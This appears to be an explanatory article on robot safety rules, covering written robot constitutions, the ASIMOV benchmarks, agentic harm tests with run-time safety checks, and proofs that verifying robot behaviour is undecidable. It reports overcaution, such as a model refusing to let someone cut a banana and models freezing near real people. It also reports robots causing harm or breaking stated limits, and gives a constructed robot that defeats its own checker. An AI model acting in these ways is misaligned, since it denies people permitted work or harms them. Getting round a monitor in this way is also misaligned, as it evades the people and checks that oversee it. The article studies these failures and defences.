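| "Do not place objects above people" | allowed | allowed, toddler not detected | forbidden |
| "Do not put heavy objects on shelves above seats" | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

None of these versions protects the toddler. The rule "Keep pans 20 centimetres from the edge" probably would, because the robot can follow it without detecting her.

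### Specific rules, general rules and conflicts

The rule about pans doesn't cover knives or kettles, so builders who rely on specific rules need many of them. The best generated constitution had 128 rules and about 298,000 characters, or roughly 100 printed pages. Few people would review it all, and a robot that has to process it with each request responds more slowly. A constitution of 32 rules and about four pages seems more practical. It averaged 82.3% over the normal and reversed tests, only two points less than the best one.

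Sermanet and colleagues argue that specific rules also depend less on the model's values. Deciding whether a robot has left a fenced area, for example, takes little judgment about good and bad. But a specific rule can be wrong for most places. One generated rule barred robots from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit some care homes but would make a robot nearly useless in an office.

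General rules leave more to interpretation. In a live test over a video call, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. The researchers considered the banana refusal a failure of common sense but thought people might reasonably disagree about the egg. Amending rules tended to make them more general and wordier. It improved several constitutions but made Asimov's laws worse, so amended rules need testing.

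Rules can also contradict each other. AutoRT's constitution requires a robot to obey people unless this would injure someone or endanger the robot, but it also forbids contact with sharp objects. If someone orders the robot to put away a knife, and it can do so safely, these rules conflict and neither takes priority. The model will still produce an answer, but nobody can tell from the constitution's text what it will be. The program that merged rules for the ASIMOV constitutions checked for conflicts when adding rules, but Sermanet and colleagues left detecting conflicts during amendment to future work.

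### Later versions of the benchmark

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added generated videos and tests of a robot's physical limits. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. The highest score for judging whether an action was safe was 74%. All model families recognised risks less accurately in videos than in text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5.

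In the tests of physical limits, a prompt might state that the robot could not lift more than 20 kilograms, and the model had to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Although the prompts gave the limits, the models still had to estimate the objects' weights and shapes from the picture.

Jindal and colleagues excluded scenes on which their human raters disagreed too much. This makes the scoring fairer but removes the ambiguous cases in which a written rule is hardest to apply. They also found that smaller, faster models generally did worse. More computation before each answer helped these models, but a robot that has to catch a falling pan has no time for a long calculation.

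Google reported better results for its 2026 robot models, though these are a developer's results for its own products. According to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, the model of that name beat the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on written injury scenes and 10% on videos. Hansen and Xu (2026) claim in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that its successor outperformed both ER 1.6 and other companies' leading models at respecting physical limits and noticing people nearby.

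Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports that the new model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. A customer who moves an existing constitution to the new model should expect some decisions to change, even if average performance improves, and should retest them.

### From a right answer to a safe action

A model can answer every question about a hazard correctly and still control a robot badly. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) therefore treats safety as a property of the decisions a robot makes while acting, including when to slow down, ask or stop. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that testing rule-following and yes-or-no judgements is not enough, and they include 540 tasks that unfold over time. In July, Parada (2026) announced Google's ASIMOV-Agentic in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. ASIMOV-Agentic measures whether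 a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts which tasks are possible and asks for help when unsure.

Zhu and colleagues had models control a robot arm through whole tasks, 92 in simulation and 13 on physical robots. In one, the robot is putting a dumbbell into a laundry basket when a cat jumps in. In another, the robot moves a pan that is being heated and has to remember that it is hot when a person then asks for it to be put in her hands. The six current models tested, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, had harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92%. The highest rate equals 10 out of 13, so it probably comes from the physical robot tasks. Because "harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, and some tasks involved deliberate attempts to mislead the robot, the rates do not predict how often a household robot would injure anyone. But the models also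 made actual mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, dropped a phone into a bowl of water.

The researchers then gave the models a written safety policy and added three checks, which used the same policy. A separate, faster model scored the task, each proposed action and each irreversible step, such as opening the gripper. The robot could go ahead only if the score was above a threshold:

allow if *s* > *τ*, otherwise reject

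Here *s* is the safety score and *τ* is the threshold. With the same policy, one of the two checking models tested made more accurate decisions than the other. A general-purpose model was also slow, taking about 20 seconds per check. Each task needed at least ten checks, which would have added more than three minutes.

With the policy and checks, all six models did less harm, and four did none on the physical robot. This is encouraging, but 13 tasks is a small sample. If each model attempted every task once, a model that causes harm in 20% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of causing none. Extra checks can also stop safe work. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of safe actions, a task with ten safe actions has an 18% chance of at least one wrong rejection, and the model must then plan again.

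Some models worked smoothly in simulation but became too cautious around people when they ran on the physical robot in similar scenes. This is another form of the freezing seen in crowds, but it came from how the models interpreted the scene. A simulation that includes people may therefore poorly predict how a robot will behave near real people.

Google's own evidence from physical robots is a demonstration. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear, but they don't report how many times they tried it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this kind of stop as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the terms for ER 2 prohibit safety-critical uses, including healthcare. A builder who needs a dependable stop can add a conventional distance sensor that halts the motors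 regardless of how the model interprets the scene.

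## What can and cannot be proved about a robot's rules

A distance sensor that halts the motors is simple enough for an engineer to check completely. But no tool can correctly determine, for every robot program, whether the robot will ever break a stated safety property. This limit follows from work that Alan Turing began in 1936. Engineers can still check many particular robots. Whether they can check a given robot depends on what it remembers, what it senses and where it moves.

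### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, which of the two will happen. It is undecidable, and Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, give a short proof:

- Suppose that a program *H* solves the problem. Given any program *B* and any input *y*, it always finishes and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
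- Use *H* to build another program, *D*. Its input is the text of a program *B*, and it runs *H* to find out whether *B* halts when given its own text. If *H* outputs "halts", *D* enters an endless loop. If *H* outputs "runs forever", *D* stops.
- Now give *D* its own text. If *D* stops, *H* must have output "runs forever", which is wrong. If *D* runs forever, *H* must have output "halts", which is also wrong.

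So *H* cannot exist. A faster computer would not help, because the proof puts no limit on how long *H* may take.

Programs that never stop are hard to recognise. Running a program that halts will eventually show that it does, but a program still running after a year may be about to stop or may run forever. Undecidability means only that every checker fails on some programs, and many programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that runs each of its lines at most once always finishes.

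Rice's theorem extends the result to every property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns the program's results and not its text. For example, whether a program ever prints the word "go" is undecidable, although it is easy to check whether the program has fewer than 1,000 lines. Given any program *B* and input *y*, one can write a new program that silently runs *B* on *y* and then prints "go". The new program prints "go" exactly when *B* halts on *y*, so a perfect checker for "go" would solve the halting problem. Logicians call this kind of argument a reduction.

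### Nine robots on a line

One robot in one known map is a much easier case. Suppose a deterministic robot has 10 memory states and moves among 100 cells, and nothing else in the map moves. There are only 1,000 combinations of state and cell, so the robot must repeat one within 1,000 steps. From then on it repeats the same cycle forever, so a checker only has to follow it until the first repeat.

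But a robot's makers rarely know the map in advance. A cleaning robot has to work in every customer's home, and there is no limit to the number of possible floor plans. In *Verification of Asynchronous Mobile-Robots in Partially-Known Environments*, Aminof, Murano and colleagues proved that checking whether a group of robots behaves correctly on every map of a given class is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always give the right answer. This is true even if the maps are just straight lines of places. The robots in the proof have finite memory and move one place at a time. Each can sense only whether it is at an end of the line and which robots share its place.

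The proof makes nine such robots imitate a counter machine, a simple computer with two counters, each holding a whole number from zero upwards. Its program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether a counter is at zero. With only these operations, the machine can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, and its halting problem is also undecidable.

A robot with finite memory can walk arbitrarily far, so its distance from another robot can represent a number too large for it to store. In the proof, one robot marks zero, and each "counter robot" represents half its distance from that marker. If the marker is at place 3 and the counter robots are at places 7 and 13, the counters hold 2 and 5. To add one, a counter robot moves two places to the right.

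The two counter robots have to stay at the same instruction in the program, although neither can see the other. Four messenger robots therefore walk along the line in turn, and a counter robot takes a step only when the right messenger reaches it. The counters use only every second place, so a counter robot can distinguish this meeting from later ones, when the messenger is just passing. When one counter is at zero, another robot signals this by walking with the messenger to the other counter robot. The ninth robot checks that all the others started in the right places, and if they did not, the group soon stops.

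On a line of *n* places, the robots imitate the machine correctly as long as neither counter exceeds (*n* − 3)/2. A line of 203 places, for example, has room for counters up to 100. If the machine halts, its counters never exceed some number, so the counter robots reach their halting state on a long enough line. If the machine never halts, they don't reach it on any line. A checker that could always determine whether the robots halt on a line of some length would therefore solve the halting problem. Testing longer and longer lines can't prove that the robots never halt, because the shortest line on which they halt may be longer than any that anyone has tried.

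Aminof and colleagues adapted the proof to other tasks, such as gathering certain robots in one place. With minor changes, it also works for robots that all move at the same time, because at most one robot has a move to make at any time.

### Changes that make checking possible

Small changes to the robots or the maps can make the problem decidable again.

| Robots | Maps | Can an algorithm always decide? |
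|---|---|---|
| One | all lines, rings or trees | yes |
| One that moves exactly one cell at a time | all empty square grids | no |
| Two that sense each other from afar | all lines | no |
| Nine that sense only who shares their place | all lines | no |
| A fixed number, with a limited number of turns | all lines, rings or trees | yes |
| A fixed number that move only relative to landmarks | all grids with a limited number of obstacles | yes |

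Rubin (2015), in *Parameterised Verification of Autonomous Mobile-Agents in Static but Unknown Environments*, showed how to check a single robot on lines, rings and trees. His method translates the robot's possible journeys into a logical formula, and an algorithm can determine whether such a formula is true of every map of these kinds. For example, the method can handle a robot that leaves each junction by the exit next to the one it entered by. Such a robot reaches every part of any tree-shaped map, much as a person can get through a maze without loops by keeping one hand on the wall. The method could prove this automatically for trees with a limited number of branches at each junction.

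On a grid, one robot is enough for undecidability because its position consists of two numbers. Its distances from the west and south walls serve as the two counters, so it can imitate the counter machine. This is a problem for robot makers because a grid is the usual model of a floor. The result applies even to empty square rooms.

But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every such robot. The bumper robot is easy to analyse. One short argument proves that in an empty square room of any size, it soon reaches a wall and then circles the room forever.

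For groups, it helps to limit the number of turns, which are periods in which one robot moves while the others stand still. If the activity passes from one robot to another at most 20 times, for example, an algorithm can decide, for a wide range of tasks, whether the group completes the task on all lines, rings or trees. This holds even if the robots can sense one another from afar. With such a limit, the robots can no longer imitate the counter machine, because a longer computation needs more turns. The limit is severe for most real groups, though, since two robots that work side by side for an hour may alternate thousands of times.

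*Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Parameterised Grid-Environments* (Aminof, Murano and colleagues, 2016) restricts how the robots move instead. The robots can only follow commands such as "go east until you are past this wall", and cannot take exactly one step. If the number of obstacles is limited, an algorithm can decide whether the robots complete their task for every size of grid and every distance between the obstacles. Without that limit, the problem is undecidable again, even on a simple pattern of streets and avenues, where a robot can count blocks instead of cells.

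An algorithm that always gives an answer may still take too long. Rubin points out that the running time of his general method can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 to the power of the program's size. For the narrower question of whether a deterministic robot explores every tree and then halts, exponential time is enough, but in the worst case also necessary.

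### Robots that act on an old view

Timing can matter too. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that remember nothing of their past moves. On a ring with an unknown number of places, each robot repeatedly looks at where the others are, works out a move and makes it.

If all the robots go through this cycle together, an algorithm can decide whether two of them will ever collide. Robots without memory behave the same way however they reached an arrangement, and the check covers every collision-free starting arrangement. The algorithm therefore only has to determine whether a single step from any of these arrangements can cause a collision. It expresses that step in arithmetic with addition and comparison but no general multiplication, because methods exist for deciding whether such statements are true.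 This also works if only some of the robots go through the cycle at a time. Sangnier and colleagues used a standard solver to verify safety properties of published algorithms in this way.

If each robot moves at its own pace, it is undecidable whether robots will collide. A robot may look, pause, and then move after the others have changed places, so its old view acts as a memory. The proof uses 42 robots, most of which help imitate a counter machine. Two others stand on either side of a gap. One of them looks when the machine is in its starting state, works out that it should move into the gap, and pauses. The other moves into the gap only when the machine halts. If that happens, the first robot completes its old move and the two collide.

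Designers can avoid this by using a rule that lets at most one robot move in any arrangement. The timing then makes no difference, and collisions are decidable. An algorithm can also check whether a rule has this form. It is harder to guarantee that the robots reach their goal, because whether they can always do so is undecidable for all three kinds of timing.

### A robot that might break the law

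A robot that works alone in a known place can be just as hard to judge if its program performs unlimited computations. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, consider an observer who has a robot's program and wants to know whether the robot will always obey a set of legal or ethical rules. They assume the rules are already written in precise, formal terms.

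Rice's theorem doesn't settle this directly, because it applies to programs that compute a result and may never finish. A robot repeats an endless cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and each round must finish. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann therefore gave a separate proof for robots with unlimited memory. It covers any "non-trivial" property. Roughly, a property is non-trivial if some program always satisfies it but would sometimes violate it if the program's actions were replaced.

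The proof starts with a robot that always obeys the law and adds a background computation. The robot runs 100 more steps of this computation in each cycle, so every cycle ends. If the computation halts, the robot switches to actions that sometimes break the law. The robot is law-abiding only if the computation never halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether such robots are law-abiding would solve the halting problem.

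Suppose that in 1990 someone had built a delivery robot that searched for positive whole numbers with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* and *n* greater than 2. The robot would keep to walking pace unless it found such numbers, and then it would drive at full speed. An inspector could have read every line of the program and still not known whether the robot would ever speed up, because nobody knew whether such numbers existed. In 1994 Andrew Wiles proved that they don't, so the robot would never have sped up.

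The search needs ever larger numbers, so a real robot would run out of memory. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann acknowledged that assuming unlimited memory is unrealistic, and they proved a second result for robots with limited memory, using a robot that defeats its own checker.

In this proof, one robot is about to send a message to another, and a checker has to predict whether the message will be lawful. The checker receives both robots' programs, the second robot's current state and a description of its situation. It must always output "lawful" or "unlawful". The proof uses a situation in which at least one possible message is lawful and another is not, such as telling a vehicle to wait at a red light or to drive through it.

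A robot's program could include the checker. Before sending a message to a robot of its own kind, the robot would run the checker on that encounter and do the opposite of the prediction.

| Checker's output | Message the robot sends |
|---|---|
| lawful | "drive through" |
| unlawful | "wait" |

The checker is wrong in both cases, much as *H* was wrong about *D*. This proof does not rely on the halting problem, so it applies even to a checker that is not an algorithm, as long as the robot can consult it.

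The proof depends on quite strong assumptions: the robots can read each other's programs and states, the checker never outputs "don't know", and the checker needs little enough time and memory to run on a robot. The proof would not apply if a regulator used a checker that needs far more memory than any robot has, since no robot could run a copy. It also fails if the robots cannot obtain the checker's predictions.

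### A right answer that no algorithm always finds

The trouble can arise even when legal and ethical rules are not vague. Englert and colleagues constructed a case in which the right choice is clear and the facts determine it. They started from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley threatens one group of people unless somebody switches it onto a track where it would hit others. In some of their versions, neither choice is good, or the person at the scene lacks a crucial fact, but the final version has neither problem.

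An engineer with a villainous past installs a computer that controls a railway switch and hands over its complete source code. A robot guard must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a closed track where people are working, and release her otherwise. No algorithm can make the right choice in every such case, even if she promises that her software always responds quickly.

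The proof is another reduction. For any program *B* and input *y*, one can write switch software that receives a signal of *n* bits and runs *B* on *y* for *n* steps. If *B* halts by then, the software sends the train onto the closed track. Otherwise it leaves the switch alone. The software always responds in a time roughly proportional to *n*, but a signal that causes the disaster exists only if *B* halts. If *B* halts after ten million steps, the fault appears only with signals at least ten million bits long, so tests with shorter signals will miss it.

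Any algorithm for the guard must therefore sometimes hold an innocent engineer forever or make a wrong decision. Englert and colleagues do not say whether a human guard would do better.

A railway could avoid the problem by limiting the length of its signals. If its hardware accepts at most 20 bits per signal, only about two million signals are possible. If the software also keeps no record of earlier signals, an inspector can test every possible signal.

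Englert and colleagues wanted the law to require makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. The makers, who know why the program should be safe, would then have to find the proof. That may take years, but checking a fully written proof is mechanical. Englert and colleagues also warned that governments might misuse the theorem to excuse crimes by autonomous weapons as mathematically unavoidable errors. That would be a poor excuse, because no theorem requires anyone to use a program they cannot verify.

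### Finite, but far too large

Every question about how a robot with a finite memory will behave in a finite map is decidable, because a program could in principle check every situation. In practice, there may be too many situations to check. One robot with 10 states on a map of 100 cells has 1,000 combinations of state and position. Ten such robots have 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, joint combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 30 trillion years.

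If the robots are identical, a checker can ignore which robot is which. This reduces the number of joint states by a factor of up to 3.6 million, but still leaves more than 10²³. Many of these may be impossible to reach from the starting position, and good model checkers skip them. But real machines involve far larger numbers. The number of possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades has about 2.4 million digits. An engineer cannot test a neural network on all of them, although calculating its response to any one image takes a fraction of a second.

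A proof can cover all these situations without listing them. It usually does this with an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. The safe-distance proof uses an invariant, and so does the argument that two identical robots at a doorway stay in mirror-image positions. But no general method always finds a suitable invariant, and many programs have no simple one.

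### Allowing "don't know"

The theorems rule out checkers that are always right and always give a definite answer. A checker that may also answer "don't know" can avoid all false answers. For example, it can assume that the robot might reach any line of its program and approve the robot only if no line is dangerous.

Such a checker would not approve the delivery robot that searched for Fermat's numbers, because one line of its program would make it drive at full speed. The robot never reaches that line, so the rejection is unnecessary, but it does little harm because the maker can delete the line. A regulator who treats "don't know" as a refusal will reject some safe robots but will never approve a dangerous one, as long as the checker's model of the robot is accurate.

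A checker that never gives a false answer can still be useless, because it might output "don't know" every time. Buyers also need to know how many well-designed programs it approves and how long it takes.

### Checking while the robot runs

Engineers can use run-time monitoring instead of predicting everything a robot will ever do. A small program, called a monitor, checks each action just before the robot carries it out. If the action could lead to harm, the monitor replaces it with a safe one, such as braking.

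Suppose a robot chooses a speed ten times a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. In a room with stationary obstacles, the monitor allows a speed only if the robot could keep it up until the next check and still stop in time:

speed × 0.1 s + speed² / (2 × 2 m/s²) < distance to the nearest obstacle

At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres. If it has less, the monitor brakes, and the previous check ensures that there is still enough room. As with the safe-distance rule, the main program can choose its speeds any way it likes, even by an endless search for whole numbers.

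This is consistent with the theorem about the robot that defeats its checker. That checker has to predict the message from the program, and the robot can use the prediction to choose the other message. A monitor examines the message after the robot has chosen it, and blocks it if it is unlawful.

The method needs an action that is safe in every situation the robot may get into. Stopping is usually safe for a cart in an office, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. For the Cruise robotaxi, pulling over was the wrong response. A monitor also needs reliable measurements, as the safe-distance rule does.

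A monitor works best for safety properties, which forbid certain events, because it can stop the robot before it causes one. It cannot make a robot complete a delivery. It also cannot show that "the robot will eventually deliver the parcel" is false, since the robot might still deliver it tomorrow. With a ten-minute deadline, the monitor could detect a failure, but only after the parcel is late.

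### Are the robots in these proofs too contrived?

Nobody would build nine robots to operate two counters, or a delivery robot that breaks the law if it finds certain numbers, so the theorems may not matter for robots that people actually use. Englert and colleagues accepted that the difficult cases might be rare and artificial, but explained why it is hard to measure how rare. There are infinitely many programs, and the share that counts as difficult depends heavily on how one writes them down. Even changing how a computer stores a program's characters can greatly alter that share.

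The objection is strongest when the maker wants the robot to pass inspection, because the maker can then use simple loops, limit the robot's memory and inputs, and write the program and its proof together. An incomplete list of situations or a very large number of joint states will usually cause such a maker trouble before undecidability does.

An inspector has less assurance when judging programs from people who may want to hide something. Englert and colleagues mention computer viruses that became active only on a certain date. They also cite a 2011 report by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, that government spyware contained functions that would be unconstitutional if activated. Neither case depended on undecidability, but both show that hidden triggers are a practical concern. An inspector who knows the undecidability theorems would ask for a proof or a monitor instead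 of trying to find every trigger by reading the code.

Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 deals with narrower problems that the theorems leave open, such as a single robot bouncing through known pipes, or controllers that meet a specification with a known probability. Zhu and colleagues' checks on robot arms are run-time monitoring, but they depend on another model's output, so they give no guarantee.

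Checks of small, fixed cases have also been useful. Sangnier and colleagues report that handwritten proofs about groups of robots have contained errors, and that researchers have used model checkers to find mistakes in published algorithms. Each of those checks covered a known number of robots and places. A single failure shows that an algorithm is wrong, but an algorithm that works for five robots on a ring of 12 places may still fail on a ring of 13.
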